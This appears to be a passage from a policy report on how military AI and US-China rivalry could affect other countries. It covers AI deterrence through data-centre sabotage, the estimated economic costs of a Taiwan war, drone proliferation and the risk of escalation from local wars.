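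The same fear could operate between the United States and China. A government that expects its rival to pull ahead in AI may want to settle Taiwan's status while it still can. But a short lead in commercial models is a poor reason to start a war, especially since neither side knows how much it would help in combat. A lasting advantage in finding missiles or submarines would be a stronger and much more dangerous reason. Kempkey and colleagues also think that the danger from an AI arms race depends partly on whether the new technology favours attackers or defenders. Cheap drones near a beach would help the defenders of Taiwan, while sensors that find hidden nuclear weapons would help whoever struck first.

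### Threatening the other side's data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through "mutual assured AI malfunction", a system modelled on nuclear deterrence. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If one country made a bid for dominance, the others would sabotage it, first with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, with missiles aimed at its data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back.

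The idea is attractive because it needs no trust or treaty. A government that wants to stop a rival could begin with covert sabotage that kills nobody. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend that countries agree in advance on the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places, though. A missile launch is visible, whereas AI improves gradually, in companies that also sell chatbots to the public, so it is hard to say which training run would justify an attack. Spies would have to judge a rival's progress from incomplete evidence, which can mislead, as it did with the Chinese ship. Destroying a data centre would not destroy the model if engineers had kept a copy elsewhere. Above all, a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the victim might retaliate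 before finding out whether the attacker meant to stop at the data centre.

The threat of sabotage could also encourage the haste it is supposed to prevent. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites and finish quickly. Some of those sites could be abroad, like the regional data centres that the Pentagon wants. A country that hosted one could become a target even if it had no part in the rivalry.

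## What would a US-China war do to countries that are not fighting?

Some countries that stayed out of a war over Taiwan would lose a larger share of their GDP than the United States. The most detailed recent estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026). In its war scenario, China invades, the United States intervenes, and global GDP falls by $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in the first year. South Korea loses 23% of its GDP, Japan 14.7%, the European Union 10.9% and India 8%, compared with 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States.

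Taiwan would lose 40% of its GDP, a figure the economists took from other modern wars. If these percentages apply to 2024 GDP, the United States, China and Taiwan would together lose about $4.3 trillion. Other countries would lose the remaining $6.3 trillion or so, about 60% of the total.

### How economists reach such numbers

Bloomberg Economics counts the damage from lost trade, panic in financial markets and, most importantly, missing chips. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its supply of the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in phones and data centres, and 31% of its supply of simpler ones. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips. The economists assume that factories then cut output in line with their chip supply, because a car maker that lacks one chip cannot finish the car. Outside China, production falls by 75% in advanced electronics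 and by 65% in other industries that use chips.

These industries account for 5.3% of the world's value added, so even a complete halt would directly cause only part of the 9.6% loss of GDP. Much of the remaining loss falls on their suppliers. When car makers stop work, for example, steelmakers lose orders. The economists trace such losses through tables of what each industry buys from the others.

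The trade estimates assume that the United States and China stop trading with each other, that China and America's allies put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and that ports from Japan to Southeast Asia lose capacity. Where an industry suffers from both missing chips and lost trade, the estimates count only the larger loss. The finance estimates assume a jump in market fear about as big as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance.

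China could also blockade Taiwan without invading. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which draws on work from 2022, estimates that in a blockade, companies that need Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. Another $565 billion of trade with Taiwan would be at risk, as would $270 billion of trade with China, because banks would stop financing it. These figures don't measure lost GDP, since a company's revenue includes what it pays for parts.

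| Estimate | Scenario | What it measures | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | GDP lost in the first year | $10.6tn (9.6%) |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade lasting a year | GDP lost in the first year | About $5.9tn (5.3%) |
| Vision of Humanity | War | Loss to the world economy | $10tn |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | Loss to the world economy | $2.7tn |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Yearly activity at risk | Over $2tn |

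The two estimates for a war nearly agree, but one estimate of the cost of a blockade is more than double the other. Bloomberg also lowered its own estimate of China's losses in a war to 11% of GDP, from an earlier 16.7% reported by Taiwan News.

The February figures could also be too high or too low. They assume a year-long war, although the economists think a war of a few months is plausible. But the figures leave out nuclear weapons, attacks on the American or Chinese mainland, and a Chinese ban on exports of rare-earth magnets. If every factory that depends on chips stopped, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP. The economists consider war unlikely and a full blockade even less likely. They think the most likely outcome is a further rise in tension, which would cost the world about 0.2% of GDP.

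### Chips, ships, money, fuel and food

Chips are harder than oil to store or replace in an emergency. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that a company that switches to a different chip has to change its software and have the product certified again. Stocks would run out within weeks. Rhodium Group found that the far milder chip shortage of 2021 cut car production by nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy. Germany would again suffer more than most of Europe. The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* cites a Bloomberg estimate that a war would shrink Germany's economy by about 14% and France's by 6.5%.

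Shipping losses are easier to overstate. CSIS's *Troubled Straits* estimates that more than $2.4 trillion of goods, about 21% of the world's seaborne trade, went through the Taiwan Strait in 2024. Most of that trade could continue during a war because ships could take another route, but the detour would be expensive. When Houthi militias began attacking ships in the Red Sea in 2023, some vessels sailed around Africa instead, and the voyage from Europe to the Arabian Sea went from 19 days to 34. Longer voyages also tie up ships, so freight prices rise even on routes far from the fighting. The higher shipping costs would reach countries as distant as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over half of whose trade passes through the Sunda and Taiwan straits.

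Investors would probably react before any factory ran short of supplies. In exercises CSIS held with hedge funds, banks and other companies before Taiwan's 2024 election, participants expected markets to fall within hours of something as limited as a collision between two fighter jets. CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that an actual war would do more financial damage, at least at first, than any sanctions that followed. Poor countries could struggle to repay their debts. Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos have relied on China to extend or refinance its loans to them, and Rhodium Group expects China to pause new lending in such a crisis.

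The estimates cover fuel and food in much less detail. According to CSIS's *How Much Trade Transits the Taiwan Strait?*, Japan buys over 94% of its crude oil from the Persian Gulf and South Korea buys 71%, and much of it passes through the Taiwan Strait. Tankers could sail east of the Philippines instead, so the oil would probably still arrive, but later and at a higher price, unless the fighting also closed the ports. Taiwan imports almost all its energy.

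Food supplies would depend on fertiliser and farm machinery as well as grain shipments. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in the war with Iran has already cut fertiliser supplies. A Taiwan war could add a shortage of harvesting machines and spare parts, most of which now contain chips. Bloomberg Economics has no separate figure for fuel or food, so its total probably understates the harm to poor countries that import both.

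### The Philippines

Batanes, the northernmost Philippine province, is less than 200 kilometres south of Taiwan. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. says the Philippines will not intervene directly in a war there. But he told reporters in May that "we do not have a choice" about being involved, because Taiwan is so close and almost 200,000 Filipinos live and work there, according to Tempo's *PBBM warns of possible Taiwan crisis* (2026).

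American forces have access to nine Philippine military sites. The Philippines added the latest four in 2023, including three in northern Luzon, the part of the main island nearest Taiwan. US troops can rotate through the sites and store equipment there, but the Philippines keeps control (CNA, *Why a remote Philippine island chain near Taiwan is drawing China's attention*). In November 2026 the two governments said they would also upgrade the airport at Basco, the capital of Batanes. The longer runway would let larger aircraft land, including American military ones (DeCamp 2026, *Philippines To Upgrade Airport Near Taiwan To Expand US Military Access*).

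In May the US military brought its NMESIS anti-ship missile system to Basco for an exercise. The Straits Times' *US, Philippines deploy anti-ship missile system in Batanes near Taiwan* reports that the system has an uncrewed launcher and missiles with a range of about 185 kilometres. That is enough to cover the Bashi Channel, the deep passage between Batanes and Taiwan through which Chinese warships and submarines can reach the open Pacific. In a war the PLA would therefore have a strong reason to attack the launchers, whatever position the Philippines took.

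The Philippines might refuse to let US forces fight from its territory. Its defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, says the nine sites US forces can use there are only for logistics and that they cannot launch offensive operations from the country, according to Kurunç's *Philippinen wollen Flughafen nahe Taiwan für Zugang von US-Streitkräften ausbauen*. But Chinese commanders might not believe him, or might attack before finding out whether he is right. Bloomberg Economics thinks China could begin a war by striking nearby American bases to keep the United States out.

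Wendell Minnick, a military analyst in Taipei, thinks the Philippines would benefit from putting American forces on its small northern islands. China could then attack those forces without striking Luzon, where far more people live, he told Kastner in *US, Allies Move to Shore up Taiwan Defense*. But American forces also have access to sites on Luzon, so China might strike there too, and the northern island province of Batanes has about 19,000 residents. Other Southeast Asian governments have criticised Manila for hosting American weapons. Many Filipinos reply that an earlier, softer policy towards China only brought more Chinese incursions, according to Lee and Lee in *Southeast Asian Approaches to US-China Tensions*.

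#### Filipinos in Taiwan

Philippine officials disagree about how many Filipinos are in Taiwan. In 2025 the foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, put the number at nearly 170,000, 84% of them migrant workers (Taipei Times, 2025). That April the head of the armed forces had spoken of rescuing about 250,000, according to Inquirer's *DMW on alert, ready to aid Taiwan OFWs*. In an evacuation, the Philippines would have to compete with its neighbours for ships and aircraft. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates that between 780,000 and nearly a million Southeast Asians live in Taiwan, UDN's *菲媒：中東衝突揭撤僑侷限 東協關切台海風險因應* reports.

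The IISS counted 179 evacuations by Southeast Asian governments between 2014 and 2025, which brought home about 215,000 people, or roughly 1,200 each time. Most people left on civilian flights, from places where nobody was blocking the way. Moving 170,000 Filipinos out of Taiwan would take more than 140 evacuations of that size, and China might have closed the ports and airspace. Two weeks into the Gulf war, the Philippines had brought home about 400 workers, though it had not yet ordered a mass evacuation, according to the Daily Tribune's *DMW ready for mass repatriation of OFWs* (2026).

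Leodevic Guinid, a former vice commander of the Philippine army, says in Focus Taiwan's *Interoperability crucial for Taiwan evacuation* (2026) that the Philippines "cannot do it alone" if it has to evacuate people from Taiwan. Ngeow's *How Southeast Asia Might React in a Potential Military Conflict Over Taiwan* (2024) suggests that China could offer to help with evacuations and try to keep the fighting out of the South China Sea. Such an offer would give Beijing influence over Manila just as Washington was asking to use Philippine bases.

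Most of these workers would probably have to shelter where they were, as several Asian governments told their citizens in the Gulf to do in March. Military planners can easily overlook them. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a scenario from a German Marshall Fund study in which a war of several months causes about 50,000 civilian casualties in Taiwan. The scenario has no substantial foreign losses except among Americans and Japanese. At the same casualty rate as Taiwan's 23 million people, the 780,000 Southeast Asians there would suffer about 1,700 casualties, including some 370 Filipinos.

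#### Money, trade and sea lanes

Families in the Philippines would lose the money these workers send home. If 143,000 workers, or 84% of Lazaro's total, each send $400 a month, their families would lose about $690 million over a year, or around 2% of the roughly $35 billion that Filipinos abroad send home. Many of the families could not absorb that loss, although the country as a whole could.

The loss of trade would cost the Philippines much more. Electronics make up about half of the country's goods exports, and many of its factories assemble and test chips from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics' headline figures do not include the Philippines, but if it lost the same share of GDP as the world as a whole, it would lose about $44 billion, or nearly $400 per person. The share could be higher, because South Korea and Japan, which are also close to Taiwan and make electronics, lose a much larger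 share than average in the war scenario.

The Philippines also imports most of its oil. When the Gulf war began, the government said it had enough oil for 50 to 60 days and considered a four-day working week to save fuel, according to Sinaking and Tabile (2026), in *Gov't moves to shield OFW money*. Ships avoiding the Taiwan Strait might pass closer to the Philippines, where the Luzon Strait could also become a battlefield. Food supplies would be safer if China kept the fighting away from the South China Sea, because most of the country's imported rice crosses it from Vietnam.

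### Japan

Japan hosts tens of thousands of American troops, many of them on Okinawa, well within range of Chinese missiles. In the German Marshall Fund scenario, China's first strikes hit US forces in Japan and Guam, and Japan loses 1,000 military personnel and 500 civilians. These numbers are assumptions meant to give the study's contributors a common starting point, not a forecast.

Japanese leaders have been more open than most about joining in. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that the use of force against Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation", a legal term that would allow Japan to fight alongside an ally. China responded with military and economic pressure. Marcos says that Japan, unlike the Philippines, could choose whether to take part. Japan would have little choice, though, if missiles had already hit bases on its soil. Staying out would not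 protect its economy, since 28% of its trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to CSIS.

### What AI would add at sea

The estimates above would be nearly the same if no army used AI. They cover losses from chip shortages, blocked shipping and frightened investors, and a missile that closes a port does the same economic damage whether software or a person picked the target. The question for outside countries is how much damage military AI would add.

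Large numbers of autonomous weapons in busy waters could hit merchant ships by mistake. Drones already operate close to the shipping lanes. On 17 January 2026 a Chinese military drone entered Taiwanese airspace over Pratas, an island in the South China Sea, for the first time and left after a few minutes, according to *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). In a war there would be many more drones. If 500 autonomous drones each inspected ten merchant ships a day and mistook one ship in 1,000 for a warship, they would attack five merchant ships a day.

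Merchant ships would not stay in the war zone for weeks, because their owners and insurers would pull them out. The danger would be greatest in the first hours of a war and along the detours. Filipinos would be at risk on other countries' ships too, as they make up a large part of the world's merchant crews. In June 2024 the Houthis struck the cargo ship Tutor in the Red Sea with an uncrewed explosive boat, killing a Filipino sailor and sinking the ship. That attack was deliberate, though, and the boat did not need AI.

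Older weapons also hit the wrong ships. In the Falklands War in 1982, British warships used decoys against Argentine missiles, which then hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying supplies for the British forces. A missile that could recognise the shape of a warship might have flown past it. Sea mines, which China would probably use in a blockade, can sink any ship that sets them off. Weapons with software that identifies ships could therefore save merchant crews if they replaced these older weapons, but they would endanger crews if they led commanders to send many more weapons into waters they would otherwise have avoided.

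### Attacks that spread

Cyberattacks can also reach countries that nobody meant to attack. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya through an update to accounting software that Ukrainian companies used. It spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

NotPetya spread by fixed rules and contained no AI. An AI system could look for new weaknesses in each network it reached, which might carry an attack much further. It might also be better at checking which network it was in and stopping. Its makers would choose whether to prioritize spread or restraint, and in a war over Taiwan they might value speed over care. Bloomberg Economics expects China to open an invasion with large cyberattacks on Taiwan, whose companies have networks and customers worldwide.

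Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would do $100 billion of damage, about 1% of the estimated cost of the war. A wartime cyberattack that shut down banks or ports in several countries for weeks could do far more damage, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is or how much of the damage would be due to AI.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The most direct evidence comes from the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026, the war's second day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Another drone landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed all three incidents. Both countries host American forces, but neither had joined the attack on Iran.

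Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates into three separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of them. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that servers, storage and databases failed. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

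In the Emirates, the taxi app Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay soon reported outages, and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD had service problems, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* says millions of people could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. That number is probably too high, since the outage affected only some companies. But migrant workers, who make up much of the population, depend on such apps for their money. Amazon warned of a long recovery, and its services were still not back to normal on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*.

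Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose Amazon's Bahrain site because the US military used it. That is possible, since the military runs an unclassified version of Claude, among other things, on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military did not say whether the strikes affected its operations or whether any of its work ran in the damaged buildings.

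Only part of this damage is due to AI. Banks and taxi companies would rent servers from Amazon even without AI, and Iran also attacked the Gulf in other ways. But military AI gives armed forces a reason to rent large amounts of commercial compute, which gives their enemies a reason to attack the data centers that house it. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. An attacker who cannot see which customers use which servers will tend to assume that the military uses them.

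In a war over Taiwan, the equivalent targets would be data centres in countries such as Japan, Singapore and Malaysia. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become one of Asia's largest data centre hubs. Malaysia is not an American ally, but if Chinese planners believed that American targeting software ran in Johor, it could face sabotage or a missile strike because of a contract between two foreign organisations. China would have good reasons to hold back, since Chinese companies also use Malaysian data centres and Beijing wants Southeast Asia to stay neutral.

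### How much of the damage belongs to AI?

Little of the damage that military AI might add has been measured. Records from the Gulf show which services failed and when they recovered, but no comparable records exist for drones among merchant ships or for AI-run cyberattacks in a war. None of the economic estimates gives a separate figure for any of these kinds of damage.

The civilian AI industry could add more to the cost of a war than AI weapons do. According to Bloomberg Economics, the ten largest customers of the chipmaker TSMC have a combined market value of $14 trillion, largely because investors expect so much from AI. If that value fell by a third, shareholders would lose about $4.7 trillion. This would be a loss of wealth rather than output, but shareholders who felt poorer would spend less. Bloomberg says the financial shock could therefore be bigger than its model implies.

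Military AI could affect outside countries most by changing the chance of war. If a war costs $10.6 trillion, each extra percentage point of risk adds $106 billion to the expected loss, more than ten times the cost of NotPetya. Military AI could also lower the risk by deterring an invasion. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of cheap drones would attack the landing fleet while American ships and aircraft were still on their way.

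The argument for arming Taiwan with drones is that Beijing will not invade if it expects to fail. Bloomberg Economics thinks Chinese leaders probably already see an invasion as too risky, because defeat would be a catastrophe for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. Drones that made failure more likely would make an invasion look even riskier. Taiwan is buying drones and wants to build them without Chinese parts, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, but the opposition controls its parliament and has resisted larger defence budgets.

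There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as planned. China leads in drone manufacturing and could use the same weapons against Taiwan. It might also attack early, before the defences were ready. If deterrence failed, better defences could make the war longer. If that raised the war's cost by a fifth, to $12.7 trillion, the defences would have to cut the chance of war by more than a sixth to leave other countries better off. Cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would lower the expected yearly loss from $212 billion to $127 billion, but cutting it only to 1.8% would raise the loss to $229 billion.

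Many of the Southeast Asian officials and experts Lee and Lee interviewed doubt that deterrence will succeed. They would not welcome a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, but they consider it less catastrophic than a war, and many hoped the United States would not intervene. People in Taiwan would bear the consequences of that preference. It also depends on Beijing stopping at Taiwan, which Filipinos who have watched Chinese ships around their own islands have reason to question.

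A blockade would be harder to deter with drones than an invasion. Chinese coast guard ships could stop merchant vessels far from Taiwan's beaches without landing troops, and Taiwan would risk being blamed for starting a war if it fired first. By Bloomberg's estimates, a year-long blockade would cost the world more than half as much as a war.

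## How does the rivalry change other countries' armies and armed groups?

Taiwan and several other countries near China are spending more on defence and buying drones. AI explains only part of this. Governments in the region also fear China's ships and missiles, doubt American promises or have disputes with a neighbour. Their published budgets suggest that AI has so far changed what they buy more than how much they spend.

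### Rearmament in Asia

In August 2026 Japan's defence ministry requested 8.9 trillion yen ($55.6 billion) for the next fiscal year. That is only 0.9% above the current budget, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *Japan seeks record $56B defense budget amid military buildup*, but the ministry has not yet priced about 160 projects. Daily Sabah's *Japan looks to AI as it seeks record $55.6B defense budget* cites a Japanese newspaper report that the total could exceed 10 trillion yen. A 2022 plan had already doubled defence spending to about 2% of GDP.

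Japan's defence ministry wants an AI platform to help commanders assess the battlefield and choose targets, much as Maven does for American forces. ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) reports that Japan may use American AI, develop its own or combine the two. The ministry also plans to use attack drones alongside long-range missiles. Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* reports that the ministry wants to rely more heavily on uncrewed systems than any other organisation does.

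Japanese officials give several reasons for all this, including pressure from China, North Korea's missiles and the drone war in Ukraine. Japan also has fewer young people to recruit, which would make drones attractive even if neither China nor the United States had military AI.

Taiwan's government proposed raising defence spending by 18% in 2027, to NT$1.12 trillion, or more than 3% of GDP, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan proposes boosting 2027 defence spending 18% to a record high*. Spending grew by an average of 5% a year from 2019 to 2023, according to a US congressional study cited in Khan's (2026) *Taiwan defense doubts raised in US’ CRS report*. China's military pressure is the main reason for the increase, and Washington has also pressed Taiwan to spend more.

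Taiwan's parliament has been less keen on drones than its government. In May 2026 parliament approved $25 billion of extra defence spending, about two-thirds of what the government wanted, and left out Taiwanese-made drones. In late August it passed a separate drone bill capped at NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The government had wanted a six-year budget, but parliament will have to renew the money every year. Kessler, in *Can Taiwan Build Drones?*, attributes the opposition's resistance to concerns about cost and oversight, suspicion that the money would go to politically connected companies, and a wish to embarrass the ruling party. Some observers also point to the opposition leader's desire for warmer relations with Beijing.

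Australia is spending most of its new equipment money on traditional weapons. Defense News' *Australia refines its defense strategy and investment plan* (2026) reports that the government will spend A$425 billion on equipment and other improvements over a decade. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general quoted in the article, calls the increases for drones and missile defence "modest". Defense News' *Australia signals greater defense investment, but is urgency still lacking?* (2026) reports that nuclear-powered submarines will take up to A$96 billion and uncrewed aircraft up to A$8.1 billion. Airforce Technology's *Australia reveal top priorities in defence spending push* (2026) notes that the plan contains no additional funds for defence against drones.

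Australia has gone further with undersea drones. It has a five-year contract with the Australian arm of the American company Anduril for a large one called Ghost Shark. In October 2026, Defence Ministers announced new payloads for Ghost Shark and two other uncrewed craft (*Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026). Some of the payloads are for a joint exercise in San Diego under AUKUS, Australia's defence pact with Britain and the United States.

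India's defence budget has been shaped more by Pakistan than by the US-China rivalry. India allocated 7.85 trillion rupees for 2026–27, 15% more than in the previous budget. Telegraph India's *Union Budget 2026* (2026) links the rise to the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, and to Chinese troops on the border and Chinese ships in the Indian Ocean. After the conflict, India spent about 400 billion rupees on emergency purchases, including drones, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026). Business Standard's *India's reactive defence spending* (2026) notes that wars and border tensions have raised Indian budgets before, but that spending tends to fall back afterwards.

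India's budget lists no separate spending on military AI, according to *Budget 2026* (Bhattacharjya and Kumar, 2026). Drones have nonetheless changed how the army organises itself, and it now has dedicated drone platoons. *Drones, Missiles and Air Defence* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that in November Defence Minister Rajnath Singh called for faster adoption of new technology, with drones, missiles and air defence among his priorities.

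Southeast Asian governments have less money and technical expertise. Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026) conclude in *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry* that most of them depend on foreign suppliers, which narrows their choices, and that hedging (keeping ties with both powers) is a rational response. The study analyses policy documents rather than purchases, and its theory already assumes that great powers constrain small ones, so it provides little evidence of how much AI these armies have. Budget increases in the region can also have causes unrelated to the rivalry. Singapore planned to spend 12.4% more on defence in 2025, and its defence minister said the increase came largely from projects that the pandemic had delayed.

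The table shows how little of the planned spending has a published price tag for drones or AI.

| Country | Drone or AI spending with a published price | Total for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥292bn for 17 surveillance drones | ¥8.9tn (2027 request) | 3.3% |
| Taiwan | NT$40bn a year, if the drone money lasts six years | NT$1.12tn (2027 proposal) | 3.6% |
| Australia | Up to A$8.1bn for uncrewed aircraft | A$425bn (2026–36) | 1.9% |
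| India | None for AI, and no separate total for drones | ₹7.85tn (2026–27) | Unknown |

These shares are too low, because Japan has not priced its AI platform or attack drones and the Australian figure leaves out undersea drones. But even if the true shares were twice as high, most of the money would still go to ships, missiles, aircraft and people. By comparison, the Pentagon wanted to spend 7.1% of its 2027 budget on AI and drones.

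### How the technology spreads

The rivalry changes other countries' forces most visibly through arms sales. The 17 drones in the Japanese request are SeaGuardians, remotely piloted sea-surveillance aircraft from the American company General Atomics. They will also bring Japan's forces closer to American suppliers and standards.

The United Arab Emirates, China's best-known drone customer in the Gulf, bought armed Wing Loong drones after Washington refused to sell it armed drones. In January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, Libya. A BBC investigation concluded that a Wing Loong had fired it, and that the only Wing Loongs in Libya at the time flew from a base where the Emirates operated them. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened US rules on drone exports, partly because China was winning customers like the Emirates. The rule change is one of the clearer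 cases in which the rivalry itself made weapons easier to buy.

Other suppliers sell to countries that want to avoid depending on either power. In February 2025 the Turkish company Baykar agreed to build drones in Indonesia with a local partner. Another Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, may have been an early example of an autonomous weapon used in combat. A panel of United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used it against retreating troops in 2020, and that it could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself. Its maker, STM, says a person must order each attack.

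Israel sold Azerbaijan the Harop, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. It can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can steer it using its camera. Azerbaijan used Harops in 2020 to destroy Armenian air defences in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

A country can also build its own weapons from commercial parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Russia's Lancet attack drones use Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers meant for robots and similar machines, to help recognise targets in the last part of their flight. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. Kempkey and colleagues also cite an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia can therefore combine American computers with Chinese electronics, although neither Washington nor Beijing officially sells it the finished weapon.

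Open-weight models are even harder to control, because an army can download them. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to process military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce it on copies people already had. The researchers trained their tool on only about 100,000 military conversations, and nobody has shown that a PLA unit used it.

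A smaller army could adapt an American or Chinese model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new one. Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that cheap open models and rising defence spending could help small and medium-sized countries catch up in AI. She calls her outlook speculative, and most leading companies are still in the United States and China.

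Finally, armies learn from one another. Iran gave Russia the design of its Shahed attack drone, and Russia now builds versions of it at Alabuga, an industrial zone east of Moscow. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the site, according to a 2025 report that Kempkey and colleagues cite. If they go, some will return with experience mass-producing drones. Iran also uses lessons from the war in Ukraine to improve weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

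The United States captured a Shahed, reverse-engineered it and built its own version, LUCAS, for American forces in the Middle East.

### Cartels and rebels

The best data on how quickly armed groups adopt cheap drones cover Mexican drug cartels. Kempkey and colleagues, citing CSIS, report 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. If attacks continued at that rate for the rest of 2023, the yearly total rose about a hundredfold in three years. Better counting may explain some of the jump after 2020, but probably not the later growth.

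There is no evidence that AI caused the rise in drone attacks. Ordinary commercial drones are cheap, and a person can learn to fly one and drop explosives from it without AI. In July 2025, news reports said that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the rise in attacks came well before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues write that human skill, rather than AI, has spread so far.

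In a similar case, Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest part because the rebels had been making their own drones since 2019.

AI could replace some of that skill. Terminal guidance, which has raised hit rates in Ukraine, would let a poorly trained operator hit a target despite jamming. Software that controls several drones at once would let one person carry out an attack that now takes a team. Kempkey and colleagues think that skills from war zones will probably make terrorist attacks more likely to succeed but probably won't lead groups to attempt more of them, because learning a technique does not give a group a new motive. They also note that armed groups with close ties to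 local people have reasons to avoid mass killing. Those reasons apply more to rebels who want to govern than to small groups with no supporters to lose.

### Can a local war draw in both powers?

Most research on AI and war is about direct fights between great powers. In their August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars without great powers on both sides deserve more attention, such as civil wars, wars between smaller countries, and proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposing sides without fighting each other directly. In 2024, 61 armed conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

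They describe the path from a local war to a great-power war as four steps:

great-power wars = rate of local wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − successful calming)

The first term is how often local wars occur. The second is the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, and the third is the chance that their involvement creates serious pressure to escalate. The last is the chance that diplomacy and restraint fail to calm the crisis.

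Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula. As an illustration, suppose five local wars start each year, great powers back opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those cases produce a serious crisis, and governments calm 95% of these crises. That gives 5 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years on average.

The result is better understood as the expected number of great-power wars arising from local ones each year, because the first term is a rate. The paper labels it the probability of a great-power war given a local one, but that probability is the product of the other three terms, which is 0.1% here.

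Calming crises is the step that matters most in this example. If AI made outside powers more willing to get involved, raising the chance that they do from 20% to 25%, the expected number of wars would rise by a quarter. If AI made crises harder to calm, so that governments succeeded 90% of the time instead of 95%, the number would double, because the failure rate would rise from 5% to 10%.

A second formula covers indirect effects. Even if no local war escalates into a great-power war, many local wars together could make great powers trust each other less or encourage them to build new weapons. The formula multiplies the existing risk of great-power war by an "instability" factor, so a factor of 1.2 would raise the risk by 20%.

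#### What they conclude

Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that AI will make proxy wars more dangerous. Cheap drones may make it easier for outside powers to get involved, and disinformation may make crises harder to calm. They are nearly certain that local wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but call the effect on the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They don't estimate how much these risks rise or how likely a direct great-power war is, so they cannot say how the danger from proxy wars compares with the danger of a great-power war.

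Their most worrying example is the South China Sea, where Chinese ships regularly confront Philippine ones near Second Thomas Shoal. Manila keeps a small garrison there on a grounded warship, and the United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. A collision or shooting there could bring in American forces even without a war over Taiwan.

Another of their examples, that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, is less convincing because something similar happened in 1971. During their war that year, President Nixon sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal to support Pakistan, and the Soviet Union, which had just signed a treaty with India, sent its own warships.

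#### The Cold War objection

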